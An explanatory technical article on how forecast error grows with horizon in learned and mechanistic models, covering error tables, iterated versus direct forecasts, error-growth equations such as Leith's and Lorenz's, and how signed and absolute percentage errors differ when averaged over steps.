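# How forecast error grows with horizon in learned and mechanistic models, and how to average it over steps

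## Multi-step forecasts, the two kinds of model, and how their errors are recorded

A multi-step forecast predicts several successive times from a single starting point, such as the temperature on each of the next ten days or the number of deaths from an infection in each of the next four weeks. Its error usually grows with distance into the future. The *Forecaster User Guide* from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) gives as a general rule that every forecast is uncertain and that the uncertainty increases with lead time, the weather forecaster's term for distance ahead. The rate of growth varies considerably with the system, the model, and the way the errors are summarized.

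Forecasters build their models in two main ways. A learned model learns from past data how to step forward in time, while a mechanistic model starts from equations that describe how the system works. Comparing the two over many steps requires keeping a record of their errors.

### The table of errors

The forecast origin is the time at which someone makes a forecast, and no data from after that time may enter it. Steps count forward from the origin: step $h$ lies $h$ time steps ahead, and the last step, $H$, is the horizon. One forecast therefore produces $H$ errors. If the forecaster then moves the origin forward and forecasts again, the errors form a table with one row per origin and one column per step. For weekly forecasts with a horizon of four, the cells refer to these weeks:

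| Origin | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of week 10 | week 11 | week 12 | week 13 | week 14 |
| End of week 11 | week 12 | week 13 | week 14 | week 15 |
| End of week 12 | week 13 | week 14 | week 15 | week 16 |

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, separate the same two directions. Forecasts from one base time at varying horizons make up a row, and forecasts from varying base times at one horizon make up a column. Hyndman's forecasting function tsCV also returns errors in this layout, as a matrix in which each row is labelled with the date of the last training data and each column is a horizon. Averaging down each column gives the error curve, which shows the error at each step.

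A table with one row is a weak basis for such a curve. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, point out that a single fixed origin gives one error per step, which may only reflect an unusual stretch of the series. When a series is long enough, they usually prefer a rolling origin, which fills many rows.

The columns can hold different numbers of forecasts. In *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, Rama, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the origin forward a week at a time and forecast one to four weeks ahead. On two simulated epidemics, they used the same origins in every column, 27 for the slower epidemic and 17 for the faster. On London's first COVID-19 wave, they shortened the horizon as the data came to an end, so the step-4 column lacks the latest origins and holds fewer forecasts than the step-1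 column.

A forecast must not use data from after its origin, but this rule is easy to break. Hewamalage and colleagues tested this on a random walk, a series that moves by a fresh random amount at each step, so no method can truly beat repeating the last value. They split the series into slow and fast components and forecast the components 20 steps ahead from 50 origins. When they redid the split at each origin, the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size, was 5.65, compared with 3.46 for repeating the last value. When they split the whole series once, in advance, the error fell to 3.12 because the slow components contained information from after the origin.

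### Learned, mechanistic and hybrid models

ECMWF forecasts the same weather with both kinds of model. Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) is mechanistic. It computes the evolution of the atmosphere, waves and ocean from physical equations, with simplified formulas for processes smaller than its grid cells. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is learned. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. Its developers first fitted it to ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to 2022. The output of such a network can break physical limits unless something is added to prevent it, and an earlier version of AIFS forecast negative rainfall. The developers fixed this by bounding the output. ECMWF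 moved AIFS to version 2, and the IFS to a new cycle, on 12 May 2026.

A hybrid model combines the learned and mechanistic approaches. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) uses one called NeuralGCM, in which a physics-based core computes the large-scale flow of air and learned components represent the processes too small for the grid.

Epidemics give a mechanistic example small enough to write down. Rama and colleagues divide the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious, recovered or dead, with an equation for each group. For the infectious share $i$ of an age group, with $e$ the share exposed but not yet infectious, the equation is

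$$\frac{di}{dt} = \varepsilon e - \xi i$$

Exposed people become infectious at rate $\varepsilon$, and infectious people recover or die at rate $\xi$. The team took both rates from the medical literature, using averages of 3.7 days in the exposed state and 2.5 days in the infectious state. For London, they estimated only two numbers from the weekly deaths: the basic reproduction number (how many people one case infects when everyone is susceptible) and the delay before a death enters the official count.

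So a mechanistic model also fits data, and differs from a learned one in degree. The London modellers chose the form of their equations and then estimated two numbers in them from data, whereas AIFS learned its whole rule from data. Learned models can also depend on mechanistic ones. Moldovan and colleagues note that learned weather models mostly depend on ERA5 and on analyses from the physics-based IFS, both for training and for their starting conditions.

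Rama and colleagues set their mechanistic model against a hybrid of a different design from NeuralGCM, a physics-informed neural network. During training the network minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODE}}$$

The first term measures the mismatch with the training data, the second measures departures from the epidemic equations, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second. The equations here act as a penalty on a flexible function, whereas in NeuralGCM the mechanism is part of the model itself.

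### Iterated and direct forecasts

AIFS predicts six hours ahead and no further. To reach ten days it takes its own output as input and repeats the step 40 times. This is an iterated forecast, which many papers call recursive. In the simplest case, where the rule $g$ needs only the latest value, it runs

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = g(y_t), \qquad \hat{y}_{t+2} = g(\hat{y}_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{y}_{t+3} = g(\hat{y}_{t+2}), \ \ldots$$

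where $t$ is the origin, $y$ an actual value and $\hat{y}$ a forecast. A direct forecast predicts step $h$ from the origin in one jump, $\hat{y}_{t+h} = g_h(y_t)$. Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, reserve the word "direct" for the version with a separate model for each of the $H$ steps, and treat a single model that outputs all the steps together as another strategy. The usage is not settled: *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) draws the same line and then calls its own all-at-once forecasts direct. Both versions jump from the origin without passing through intermediate predictions, and both count as direct in the wider sense.

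In an iterated forecast, an early mistake can carry into every later step. Separate direct models avoid that, but each has to learn its own step from the data, and nothing links the forecast for step 5 to the one for step 4. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and Abdallah, 2025) shows that nonlinear models can break the textbook rule about which strategy has the larger systematic error and which is more sensitive to the training sample. Training can also reduce the difference between the strategies. After the six-hour phase, Moldovan and colleagues trained AIFS further on its own predictions, lengthening the run one step at a time to 72 hours, so that its training inputs included its own errors.

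Mechanistic models can also produce forecasts by iteration. The stochastic epidemic model of Rama and colleagues moves people between groups in short time steps, and weather equations also advance step by step. A comparison between two kinds of model can therefore be unfair if it unintentionally compares direct forecasts with iterated ones. Hewamalage and colleagues cite an example from within machine learning. Zeng and colleagues (2022) attributed most of the apparent gains of transformers, a type of neural network, in long forecasts to comparing their direct forecasts with iterated ones from older methods.

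### Error measures

The signed error is forecast minus actual value,

$$e = \hat{y} - y$$

so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. The textbook chapter *Error measures* adopts this order because it matches everyday intuition, and ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements* prescribes it for weather. Hyndman and Koehler subtract the other way round, as do Hewamalage and colleagues and the tsCV software, so an over-forecast of 5 appears in their work as −5. Anyone comparing biases across papers has to check this first. Absolute and squared errors come out the same either way.

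For $n$ forecasts with errors $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ and actual values $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, all positive, the usual summaries are these:

| Measure | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error (ME) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum e_i$ | that of the data, signed |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum \lvert e_i \rvert$ | that of the data |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum e_i^2}$ | that of the data |
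| Mean percentage error (MPE) | $\frac{100}{n}\sum \frac{e_i}{y_i}$ | per cent, signed |
| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | $\frac{100}{n}\sum \frac{\lvert e_i \rvert}{y_i}$ | per cent |
| Weighted MAPE (WMAPE) | $100 \times \frac{\sum \lvert e_i \rvert}{\sum y_i}$ | per cent |

Demographers call the MPE the MALPE, for mean algebraic percentage error.

The mean error measures bias, the tendency to miss in one direction, and the MAE measures how far off the forecasts are. *Error measures* gives an example in which an unbiased forecast has a larger MAE than a biased one. Demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. A constant forecast of 11 has a mean error of zero and an MAE of 1. A forecast that follows the alternation but is always half a unit too low has a mean error of −0.5 and an MAE of 0.5.

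The RMSE gives more weight to large misses than the MAE does. If one of the ten actual values in that example changes from 10 to 20, the MAE of the constant forecast rises from 1 to 1.8 and its RMSE rises from 1 to 3.

Percentage errors can be compared between series of different sizes, but calculating them requires dividing by the actual value, which fails when that value is zero. The WMAPE divides only once, by the total of the actual values, so it can still be calculated when some of them are zero. It equals the average of the individual absolute percentage errors, weighted by the actual values. Hewamalage and colleagues call it the WAPE.

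Any of these formulas works on a single row of the error table, a single column, or the whole table. Wolff and colleagues compute a pooled RMSE, which is a single RMSE over every origin and every step. Rama and colleagues report their scores for each step and in aggregate.

A score also needs a baseline for comparison. The persistence baseline, or naïve forecast, predicts that the last observed value will not change, so $\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t$ for every $h$. It takes almost no computing and can be hard to beat. On a set of daily exchange rates, Hewamalage and colleagues found that it had a lower error than Autoformer, a neural network for long forecasts that needs hours of computing on an ordinary processor. This held at each of the four horizons they tried, from 96 to 720 days. At 720 days the MAE was 0.694 for persistence and 0.963 for their run of Autoformer. For seasonal series they recommend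 a stronger baseline, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season.

Dividing a model's error by the baseline's error on the same cases gives a baseline-normalised error,

$$\frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where $E$ is any of the unsigned measures. A value above 1 means that the model did worse than the baseline. Rama and colleagues normalise in this way, with persistence in the denominator.

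### A four-step example

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and do not show which kind of model is better. A mechanistic model and a learned model each forecast four steps from the same origin, where the last observed value is 95.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 100 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Mechanistic forecast | 102 | 126 | 92 | 60 |
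| Signed error | +2 | +6 | +12 | +20 |
| Percentage error | +2% | +5% | +15% | +50% |
| Learned forecast | 90 | 132 | 68 | 48 |
| Signed error | −10 | +12 | −12 | +8 |
| Percentage error | −10% | +10% | −15% | +20% |
| Persistence forecast | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Signed error | −5 | −25 | +15 | +55 |

At step 4 the mechanistic model forecasts 60 and the actual value is 40, so the signed error is +20 and the percentage error is 20/40, or +50%. Its errors grow at every step and all have the same sign. The learned model's errors change sign from step to step, so they offset each other when the signed errors are averaged.

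Even the shape of the learned model's error curve depends on the unit. In the units of the data, its absolute errors over the four steps are 10, 12, 12 and 8, so the last is smaller than the first. As percentages of the actual values, they are 10, 10, 15 and 20. The percentage error doubles because the actual value has dropped to 40 by step 4, and 8 is 20% of 40.

Two questions arise when tables like this one hold real forecasts from many origins. Which kind of model's error grows faster with horizon, and why? And how much can a reader learn about an error curve from its average over all steps?

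## What mathematics says about error growth

The same formulas describe error growth in learned and mechanistic models, but with different values for the error in the starting state, the error the model adds at each step, and the factor by which earlier errors grow per step.

### Three basic curves

Some error would remain even if a forecaster knew the true rule exactly. In a random walk, each step adds a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_u$. After $h$ steps, a forecast that repeats the last observed value misses by the sum of $h$ shocks. The variances of independent shocks add up, so

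$$\text{RMSE}_h = \sigma_u\sqrt{h}$$

The error doubles between step 1 and step 4, and takes until step 16 to double again.

A mean-reverting series drifts back towards a long-run average. If $y$ measures the distance from that average, the simplest case is

$$y_{t+1} = \varphi y_t + u_{t+1}, \qquad 0 < \varphi < 1$$

where $u$ is the shock. The best forecast, $\varphi^h y_t$, moves towards the average as $h$ grows. Shocks still accumulate, but each one shrinks by the factor $\varphi$ at every later step. The general $h$-step formula in Chevillon and Hendry's *Non-Parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes* (2004) gives for this case

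$$\text{RMSE}_h = \sigma_u\sqrt{1 + \varphi^2 + \varphi^4 + \ldots + \varphi^{2(h-1)}} = \sigma_u\sqrt{\frac{1-\varphi^{2h}}{1-\varphi^2}}$$

The curve rises towards $\sigma_u/\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}$, which is the standard deviation of the series itself.

A chaotic system needs no shocks. Its rule is deterministic, but two runs that start almost alike drift apart, so a small error $E_0$ in the starting state grows as

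$$E(t) = E_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

The rate $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent of the system, and a positive value is the mark of chaos. The growth has to stop when the two runs are as far apart as two unrelated states of the system. In 1982 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this saturation with an S-shaped curve, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to the room left below the ceiling $E_\infty$:

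$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \lambda E\left(1 - \frac{E}{E_\infty}\right)$$

The table compares the three curves for convenient values of the constants.

| RMSE or error at | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 10 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, $\sigma_u = 1$ | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.16 | 4.47 |
| Mean-reverting, $\sigma_u = 1$, $\varphi = 0.8$ | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| Chaotic, $E_0 = 0.01$, $\lambda = 0.5$, $E_\infty = 1$ | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

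Solving the exponential formula for time shows how long a chaotic forecast stays within a tolerance $E_{\text{tol}}$:

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{E_{\text{tol}}}{E_0}$$

Each halving of the starting error therefore keeps the forecast within a given error for an extra $(\ln 2)/\lambda$ steps, or about 1.4 steps when $\lambda = 0.5$.

Lyapunov exponents describe how infinitely small errors grow over infinitely long times, as Vannitsem explains in *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017), but real errors have a finite size and real forecasts end after days. In the models that Vannitsem reviews, the average error first grows in a complicated, non-exponential way. If it is still small enough after that, it grows at the rate the exponent gives, and finally it levels off.

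### The bound for an iterated forecast

No real model has the exact rule. Write $f$ for the true rule, $g$ for the model, $x_n$ for the actual state after $n$ steps and $\hat{x}_n$ for the forecast, and let $e_n$ be the distance between them. One step later the distance is

$$e_{n+1} = \lVert g(\hat{x}_n) - f(x_n)\rVert$$

Adding and subtracting $g(x_n)$, the model's prediction from the correct state, splits this into two parts:

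$$e_{n+1} \le \lVert g(\hat{x}_n) - g(x_n)\rVert + \lVert g(x_n) - f(x_n)\rVert \le L e_n + \varepsilon$$

In the left-hand part the model starts from two different states, and $L$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between them. In the right-hand part the model starts from the correct state, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error it makes in one step. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

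$$e_1 \le Le_0 + \varepsilon, \qquad e_2 \le L^2e_0 + \varepsilon(1 + L), \qquad e_3 \le L^3e_0 + \varepsilon(1 + L + L^2)$$

and after $n$ steps

$$e_n \le L^n e_0 + \varepsilon\left(1 + L + \ldots + L^{n-1}\right) = L^n e_0 + \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}$$

When $L = 1$, the sum in brackets is $n$. The model stretches an error from the first step at each of the $n-1$ later steps, and it doesn't stretch an error from the last step.

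With a perfect starting state and a one-step error of 1, the bound takes these values. The last column is explained below.

| $L$ | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3.2 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 7.4 | 26 | 187 | 9.2 |

The bound never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L) = 5$ when $L = 0.8$, but when $L = 1.2$ it soon exceeds any limit on the system's error and stops being informative.

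The bound is a worst case because it assumes that every new error pushes the forecast further in the same direction. A model that predicts slightly too high at every step comes close to this. If the one-step errors are independent, their squares add up instead. The last column shows the result for a linear model of a single variable with independent one-step errors of typical size 1. For $L = 1$ this is a random walk, and the result is $\sqrt{10}$, about a third of the bound. Over many steps, a lasting bias therefore increases forecast error far more than noise of the same size.

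Gross (2026), in *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models*, calculates how a better one-step model extends the time before a forecast leaves its tolerance, given a perfect start. When $L = 1$, halving $\varepsilon$ doubles that time if the errors all have the same direction and quadruples it if they are independent. When $L > 1$, halving $\varepsilon$ again adds only the fixed $(\ln 2)/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now the logarithm of $L$ per unit of time.

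### Leith's equation and its successors

Meteorologists usually treat the same process in continuous time, with an equation for the average squared error $v$. Bach, Crisan and Ghil (2025), in *Forecast error growth*, review the main versions, beginning with one that C. E. Leith published in 1978:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \alpha v + s$$

Existing error grows at the rate $\alpha$, while the model's own faults add new error at the rate $s$. The solution is

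$$v(t) = \left(v_0 + \frac{s}{\alpha}\right)e^{\alpha t} - \frac{s}{\alpha}$$

where $v_0$ is the squared error at the start. Model error therefore acts like an extra initial error of size $s/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, the solution becomes $v_0 + st$, and with a perfect start the RMSE grows with the square root of time, as in a random walk. If $s$ is zero, the growth is purely exponential, and the RMSE grows at half the rate $\alpha$ because $v$ is a square.

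Leith's equation has no ceiling. Lorenz's has a ceiling but no model error. In 1987 Amnon Dalcher and Eugenia Kalnay combined the two:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = (\alpha v + s)\left(1 - \frac{v}{v_\infty}\right)$$

The ceiling slows error growth well before the error reaches it. Bach and colleagues use the example values $v_0 = 30$, $\alpha = 0.6$, $s = 80$ and $v_\infty = 9000$, in units of metres squared and days. With these values, Leith's equation, which has no ceiling, gives an RMSE of 56 metres on day 5 and 256 metres on day 10. Adding the ceiling gives 49 metres on day 5 and 89 metres on day 10, and the RMSE levels off at 95 metres.

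Bach and colleagues added random fluctuations to this last equation and fitted it to ECMWF's physics-based forecasts from January 2007. The variable was the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly the middle of the atmosphere. Fitting the forecasts' errors relative to the ERA5 reconstruction of the weather gave $\alpha = 0.50$ per day and $s = 130$ square metres per day. Fitting the growing differences between pairs of forecasts from slightly different starting states gave $\alpha = 0.61$ per day and $s = 110$ square metres per day.

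The value of 110 is hard to explain if $s$ measures model error, since both members of a pair come from the same model. Bach and colleagues attribute it to random changes that ECMWF makes to the physics in each run. But they also note that earlier studies needed a positive $s$ for pairs without such changes, so a fitted $s$ may partly describe the shape of ordinary error growth.

Some papers apply Leith's equation to the error itself instead of its square. *Analysis of model error in forecast errors* (Bednář and Kantz, 2024), for example, uses $dE/dt = \lambda E + \beta$. A constant source then adds error in proportion to time, whereas in Leith's squared version it adds error in proportion to the square root of time. Estimates of model error from the two forms are therefore not interchangeable. The linear form better suits a steady fault in the model, and Vannitsem reports theory in which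 model error at first grows as a power of time.

### Why growth rates depend on scale

A single growth rate is a simplification for any system with both small, fast parts and large, slow ones. A cloud changes within minutes or hours, while a high-pressure system lasts for days. Errors in the small features grow quickly but soon saturate because the features are small. By then, these errors have disturbed somewhat larger features, where errors grow more slowly and saturate at a higher level.

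The ECMWF fits of Bach and colleagues show this pattern. For the largest waves in the pressure field, $\alpha$ was 0.64 per day and the ceiling was 8,305 square metres, compared with 0.79 per day and 198 square metres for the shorter waves. In simulated turbulence, *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations* (2022) found that the Lyapunov exponent rises as an inverse power of the grid spacing, so a finer grid introduces faster-growing errors.

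Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, show what happens if the growth rate keeps rising as errors get smaller. They let it follow a power law,

$$\frac{1}{E}\frac{dE}{dt} = aE^{-b}$$

with positive constants $a$ and $b$, which leads to

$$E(t) = \left(E_0^{\,b} + abt\right)^{1/b}$$

Even with a starting error of zero, the time to reach a tolerance is now finite:

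$$t_{\max} = \frac{E_{\text{tol}}^{\,b}}{ab}$$

A simulated system with five coupled levels, each twice as fast and a tenth as large as the one above, shows why reducing the starting error cannot extend a forecast indefinitely. The growth rate halves whenever the error becomes ten times larger. If the last tenfold increase before the error reaches the tolerance takes eight days, the one before it takes four, the one before that two, and so on. The total stays below sixteen days, however small the starting error. Under purely exponential growth, every tenfold increase would take the same eight days, and a small enough starting error would allow a forecast of any length. For weather, fits of this kind give a limit of about two weeks.

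Leaving the small scales out of a model avoids their fast-growing errors but can make the forecast worse. Bednář and Kantz tested this on artificial atmospheres. Two nearly identical runs separated after about 30 days in a system with one scale and after about 10 days in a system with three. When they used the one-scale system to forecast systems with more scales, the missing scales harmed the forecast more than the fast-growing errors had. They also applied their analysis to ECMWF's physics-based system and calculated that model error fell by 40% between 1987 and 2011, while the growth rate of initial errors increased.

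### Where each kind of model goes wrong

A wrong starting state, $e_0$ in the bound, affects both kinds of model. The mechanistic model's own errors lie in its parameters and its structure. A wrong parameter can act at every step in the same direction. If a quantity grows at the rate $r$ and the model uses $r + \delta$, then

$$\frac{\hat{y}_{t+h}}{y_{t+h}} = \frac{y_t\, e^{(r+\delta)h}}{y_t\, e^{rh}} = e^{\delta h}$$

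The true rate cancels out of the relative error. With $\delta = 0.05$ per week, the forecast is 22% too high after four weeks and 49% too high after eight. With $\delta = -0.05$, it is 18% too low after four weeks and 33% too low after eight. Under the same growth, a starting value that is 10% too high makes the forecast 10% too high at every step.

Epidemic models are sensitive to this. Take a single population with the average stage lengths that Rama and colleagues used for London, 3.7 days exposed and 2.5 days infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the daily growth rate $r$ and the basic reproduction number $R_0$ satisfy

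$$(1 + 3.7r)(1 + 2.5r) = R_0$$

An $R_0$ of 2.5 gives $r = 0.189$, and an $R_0$ of 2.6 gives $r = 0.199$. Overestimating the reproduction number by 4% therefore makes the forecast about a third too high after four weeks, if nothing slows the spread.

Structural errors come from missing or simplified processes. Bednář and Kantz treat the error these cause in each time step as a small new error in the starting state, which then grows like any other. As in the bound, the total error is the sum of these errors, each of which has grown since the step that introduced it.

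In a learned model, the one-step fitting error takes the place of $\varepsilon$. Developers can measure it on past data, where each input is a real state. In an iterated forecast the inputs are the model's own outputs, which may look unlike anything in the training data. Gross adds this to the bound by letting the one-step error grow with the distance from the true path. The stretching factor becomes

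$$L = L_{\text{system}} + L_{\text{misfit}}$$

where $L_{\text{system}}$ is the stretching by the true rule and $L_{\text{misfit}}$ measures how quickly the model's one-step error can change as the input moves away from the true path. A system that damps errors, with $L_{\text{system}} = 0.9$, can therefore still have a forecast bound that grows exponentially if $L_{\text{misfit}} = 0.3$. A mechanistic model with the wrong structure has a misfit term as well.

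Other work uses the stretching factor of either the learned model or the true rule. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) relates multi-step error to the learned model's stretching factor, as in the derivation above. The proof in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) uses the true rule's stretching factor, so it has to measure one-step errors at the forecast states. A small test error on real states therefore doesn't guarantee a small $\varepsilon$.

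Gross describes a linear model that predicted the next state of a chaotic system from 150 past values, with a training error of about $10^{-7}$. When it ran on its own predictions, it diverged from the true path almost at once. The system's equations contain squared terms, which the linear model could not represent, so it had learned to extend the recent curve smoothly. In four chaotic systems, extra past values always lowered the one-step error, but they reliably lengthened the useful forecast only when the model also contained powers as high as those in the true equations.

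The ranking of two models can therefore change with the step. Suppose one model has $\varepsilon = 1$ and $L = 1.2$, the other has $\varepsilon = 2$ and $L = 1$, and both errors follow their bounds. The first model has the smaller error up to step 7, where the errors are 12.9 and 14, and the second has the smaller error from step 8 on. Either model could be the learned one.

### When direct forecasts help

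A direct forecast avoids repeatedly stretching the error, but it needs a separate estimate for each step. For a linear model, one can either estimate the one-step coefficient and raise it to the power $h$, or estimate the $h$-step coefficient directly. Chevillon and Hendry call this choice "the powered estimate versus the estimated power".

Raising the estimated one-step coefficient to a power can fail when the observations contain measurement noise. Suppose that a hidden quantity follows the mean-reverting rule with $\varphi = 0.9$, and that it accounts for 80% of the variance of the observed series and measurement noise for the other 20%. The best one-step coefficient is then $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. The best five-step coefficient is $0.8 \times 0.9^5 = 0.47$, because the noise in the last observation brings in the factor 0.8 only once. The iterated forecast uses $0.72^5 = 0.19$, which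 applies that factor five times and pulls the forecast back to the average much too fast. For an observed series with variance 1, the RMSE at step 5 is 0.88 for the direct forecast and 0.92 for the iterated one.

*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves results for linear systems that fit this example. If the data contain the full state of the system, the iterated one-step model has the lowest error once the data set is large. The direct model has many more coefficients to estimate, and part of its estimation error has an extra factor of $H$. If the data contain only part of the state and the model is fitted as if they were complete, direct forecasts can have much less bias than iterated ones.

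Chevillon and Hendry's results partly differ from those of Somalwar and colleagues, whose model has no unknown average level to estimate. Chevillon and Hendry's model does, and they calculate that direct estimation can have a small advantage in large samples even when the model is correct and the series is stationary, meaning that its mean and variability stay constant. In samples of realistic size, however, they find that direct forecasts gain only when the model is wrong and the series is not stationary, for instance when its growth rate shifts from time to time. The gain can then increase with the horizon.

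In the noise example, the iterated model could have matched the direct one with a one-step coefficient of 0.86, which gives 0.47 when raised to the fifth power. Fitting one step ahead gives a coefficient of 0.72 instead. Green and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models with two past values, showing that any direct two-step model can be reproduced by some one-step model. The difference then comes from the fitting. *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data* (2025) attributes the same view to the statistician Tucker McElroy.

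Iterating a nonlinear model also changes which functions it can represent. Green and colleagues use a one-step rule whose three terms are the last value, the value before it, and their product. Applying this rule twice gives a two-step rule with five terms, including the square of the last value. A direct model with the original three terms cannot represent that square. The extra terms can make the iterated forecast more or less biased, depending on the true system. They can also magnify the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. So experiments that compare the two strategies find that neither is always better.

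### How far ahead to train

Developers can also keep a one-step model but fit it to errors several steps ahead, as AIFS's developers did by training it on its own predictions out to 72 hours. In the noise example, this moves the coefficient from 0.72 towards 0.86.

*Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model that fits well over a long run also tends to do well over a short one, while the reverse need not hold. It also proves that training on longer runs makes the model harder to fit. Training adjusts the parameters to move downhill on the error surface, towards the smallest error. Over a long run in a chaotic system, a tiny change in a parameter leads to a completely different path, so the surface fills with small peaks and valleys. Their number along a line between two sets of parameters grows exponentially with the length of the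 run, but only in proportion to the length for systems that repeat a regular cycle.

In their experiments on four simulated systems, test error first fell and then rose as the training runs became longer. The best training length was usually neither one step nor the horizon of the final forecast, and in one of the systems it increased with the available computing time. The best length was also longer than one step for simulated weather, sea surface temperatures and Amazon's share price.

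The trade-off applies to mechanistic models whose parameters come from data. If the equations are exactly right and the data have no noise, the true parameters give zero error over any run, so the shortest run is best. In the experiments, the error surface also stayed smooth for much longer runs than it did for neural networks. With imperfect equations and noisy data, somewhat longer runs are again better than the shortest.

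### The ceiling

For a stationary series, the level at which the error saturates depends on the kind of forecast as well as on the system. Let the actual value $Y$ have mean 0 and variance 1. Let the forecast $X$ also have mean 0, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with $Y$. Expanding the square gives

$$\text{MSE} = E[(X - Y)^2] = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY] = \sigma^2 + 1 - 2\rho\sigma$$

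When a forecast has no skill left, $\rho = 0$. A realistic forecast still varies as much as the real series, so $\sigma = 1$, the mean squared error is 2, and the RMSE is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The long-run average never varies, so $\sigma = 0$ and the RMSE is 1. The realistic forecast does worse because it adds its own unrelated variation to that of the real series. The persistence baseline also varies as much as the series it copies, so its RMSE also ends at $\sqrt{2}$ on any series whose autocorrelation falls to zero.

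Before all skill has gone, the best forecast lies between these cases. Setting the derivative of the mean squared error with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives

$$2\sigma - 2\rho = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma = \rho$$

and the smallest possible mean squared error is $1 - \rho^2$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | RMSE with realistic variation ($\sigma = 1$) | RMSE with the best variation ($\sigma = \rho$) |
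|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Once the correlation falls below 0.5, a realistic forecast has a larger RMSE than the long-run average, although it still contains information.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) derive the formula in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* and use it to explain why learned weather models produce overly smooth forecasts. Training on squared error rewards a model for reducing the variation of whatever it cannot predict. The effect becomes stronger at long lead times when developers train over more steps. A single run of a physics-based model is not optimized this way and keeps its realistic variation. At long horizons, its RMSE can therefore be up to 41% higher than a learned model's, even when both have the same correlation with the truth. Averaging many runs of a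 mechanistic model also removes unpredictable variation, so this advantage is not unique to learned models.

The error of a model with a wrong long-run average levels off even higher, because the square of its bias adds to the mean squared error. A random walk and a quantity that keeps growing exponentially have no finite long-run variance to cap the error. For the growing quantity, the factor $e^{\delta h}$ keeps moving away from 1 as long as the growth lasts.

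## What signed and absolute percentage errors each measure

The mean percentage error (MPE) measures bias, and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) measures the size of the errors. The two can be far apart, as the four-step example shows:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | MPE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic model | +2% | +5% | +15% | +50% | +18% | 18% |
| Learned model | −10% | +10% | −15% | +20% | +1.25% | 13.75% |

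The learned model's forecasts are off by 13.75% on average, but its MPE is only +1.25% because its over-forecasts and under-forecasts almost cancel. The mechanistic model's errors all have the same sign, so they don't cancel and both figures are 18%.

### What the gap between them reveals

For $n$ forecasts, let $P$ be the sum of the positive percentage errors divided by $n$, and let $N$ be the sum of the negative ones, without their signs, divided by $n$. Then

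$$\text{MPE} = P - N, \qquad \text{MAPE} = P + N$$

Neither $P$ nor $N$ can be negative, so the MAPE can never be smaller than the absolute value of the MPE. The gap between them is

$$\text{MAPE} - |\text{MPE}| = 2\min(P, N)$$

which is twice the contribution of the less common or smaller kind of miss. For the learned model, $P = 7.5$ and $N = 6.25$, so the gap is 12.5 percentage points. Anyone who knows both averages can recover $P$ as half their sum and $N$ as half their difference.

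When the MPE is close in magnitude to the MAPE, most of the error lies in one direction and a correction may remove some of it. Dividing all four mechanistic forecasts by 1.18, a factor known only in hindsight, would bring the MPE to zero and the MAPE down to 13.6%. But it would also turn the small errors at steps 1 and 2 into under-forecasts of 14% and 11%, because the bias grows with the step while the factor stays the same. Such a correction would do little to reduce the learned model's error.

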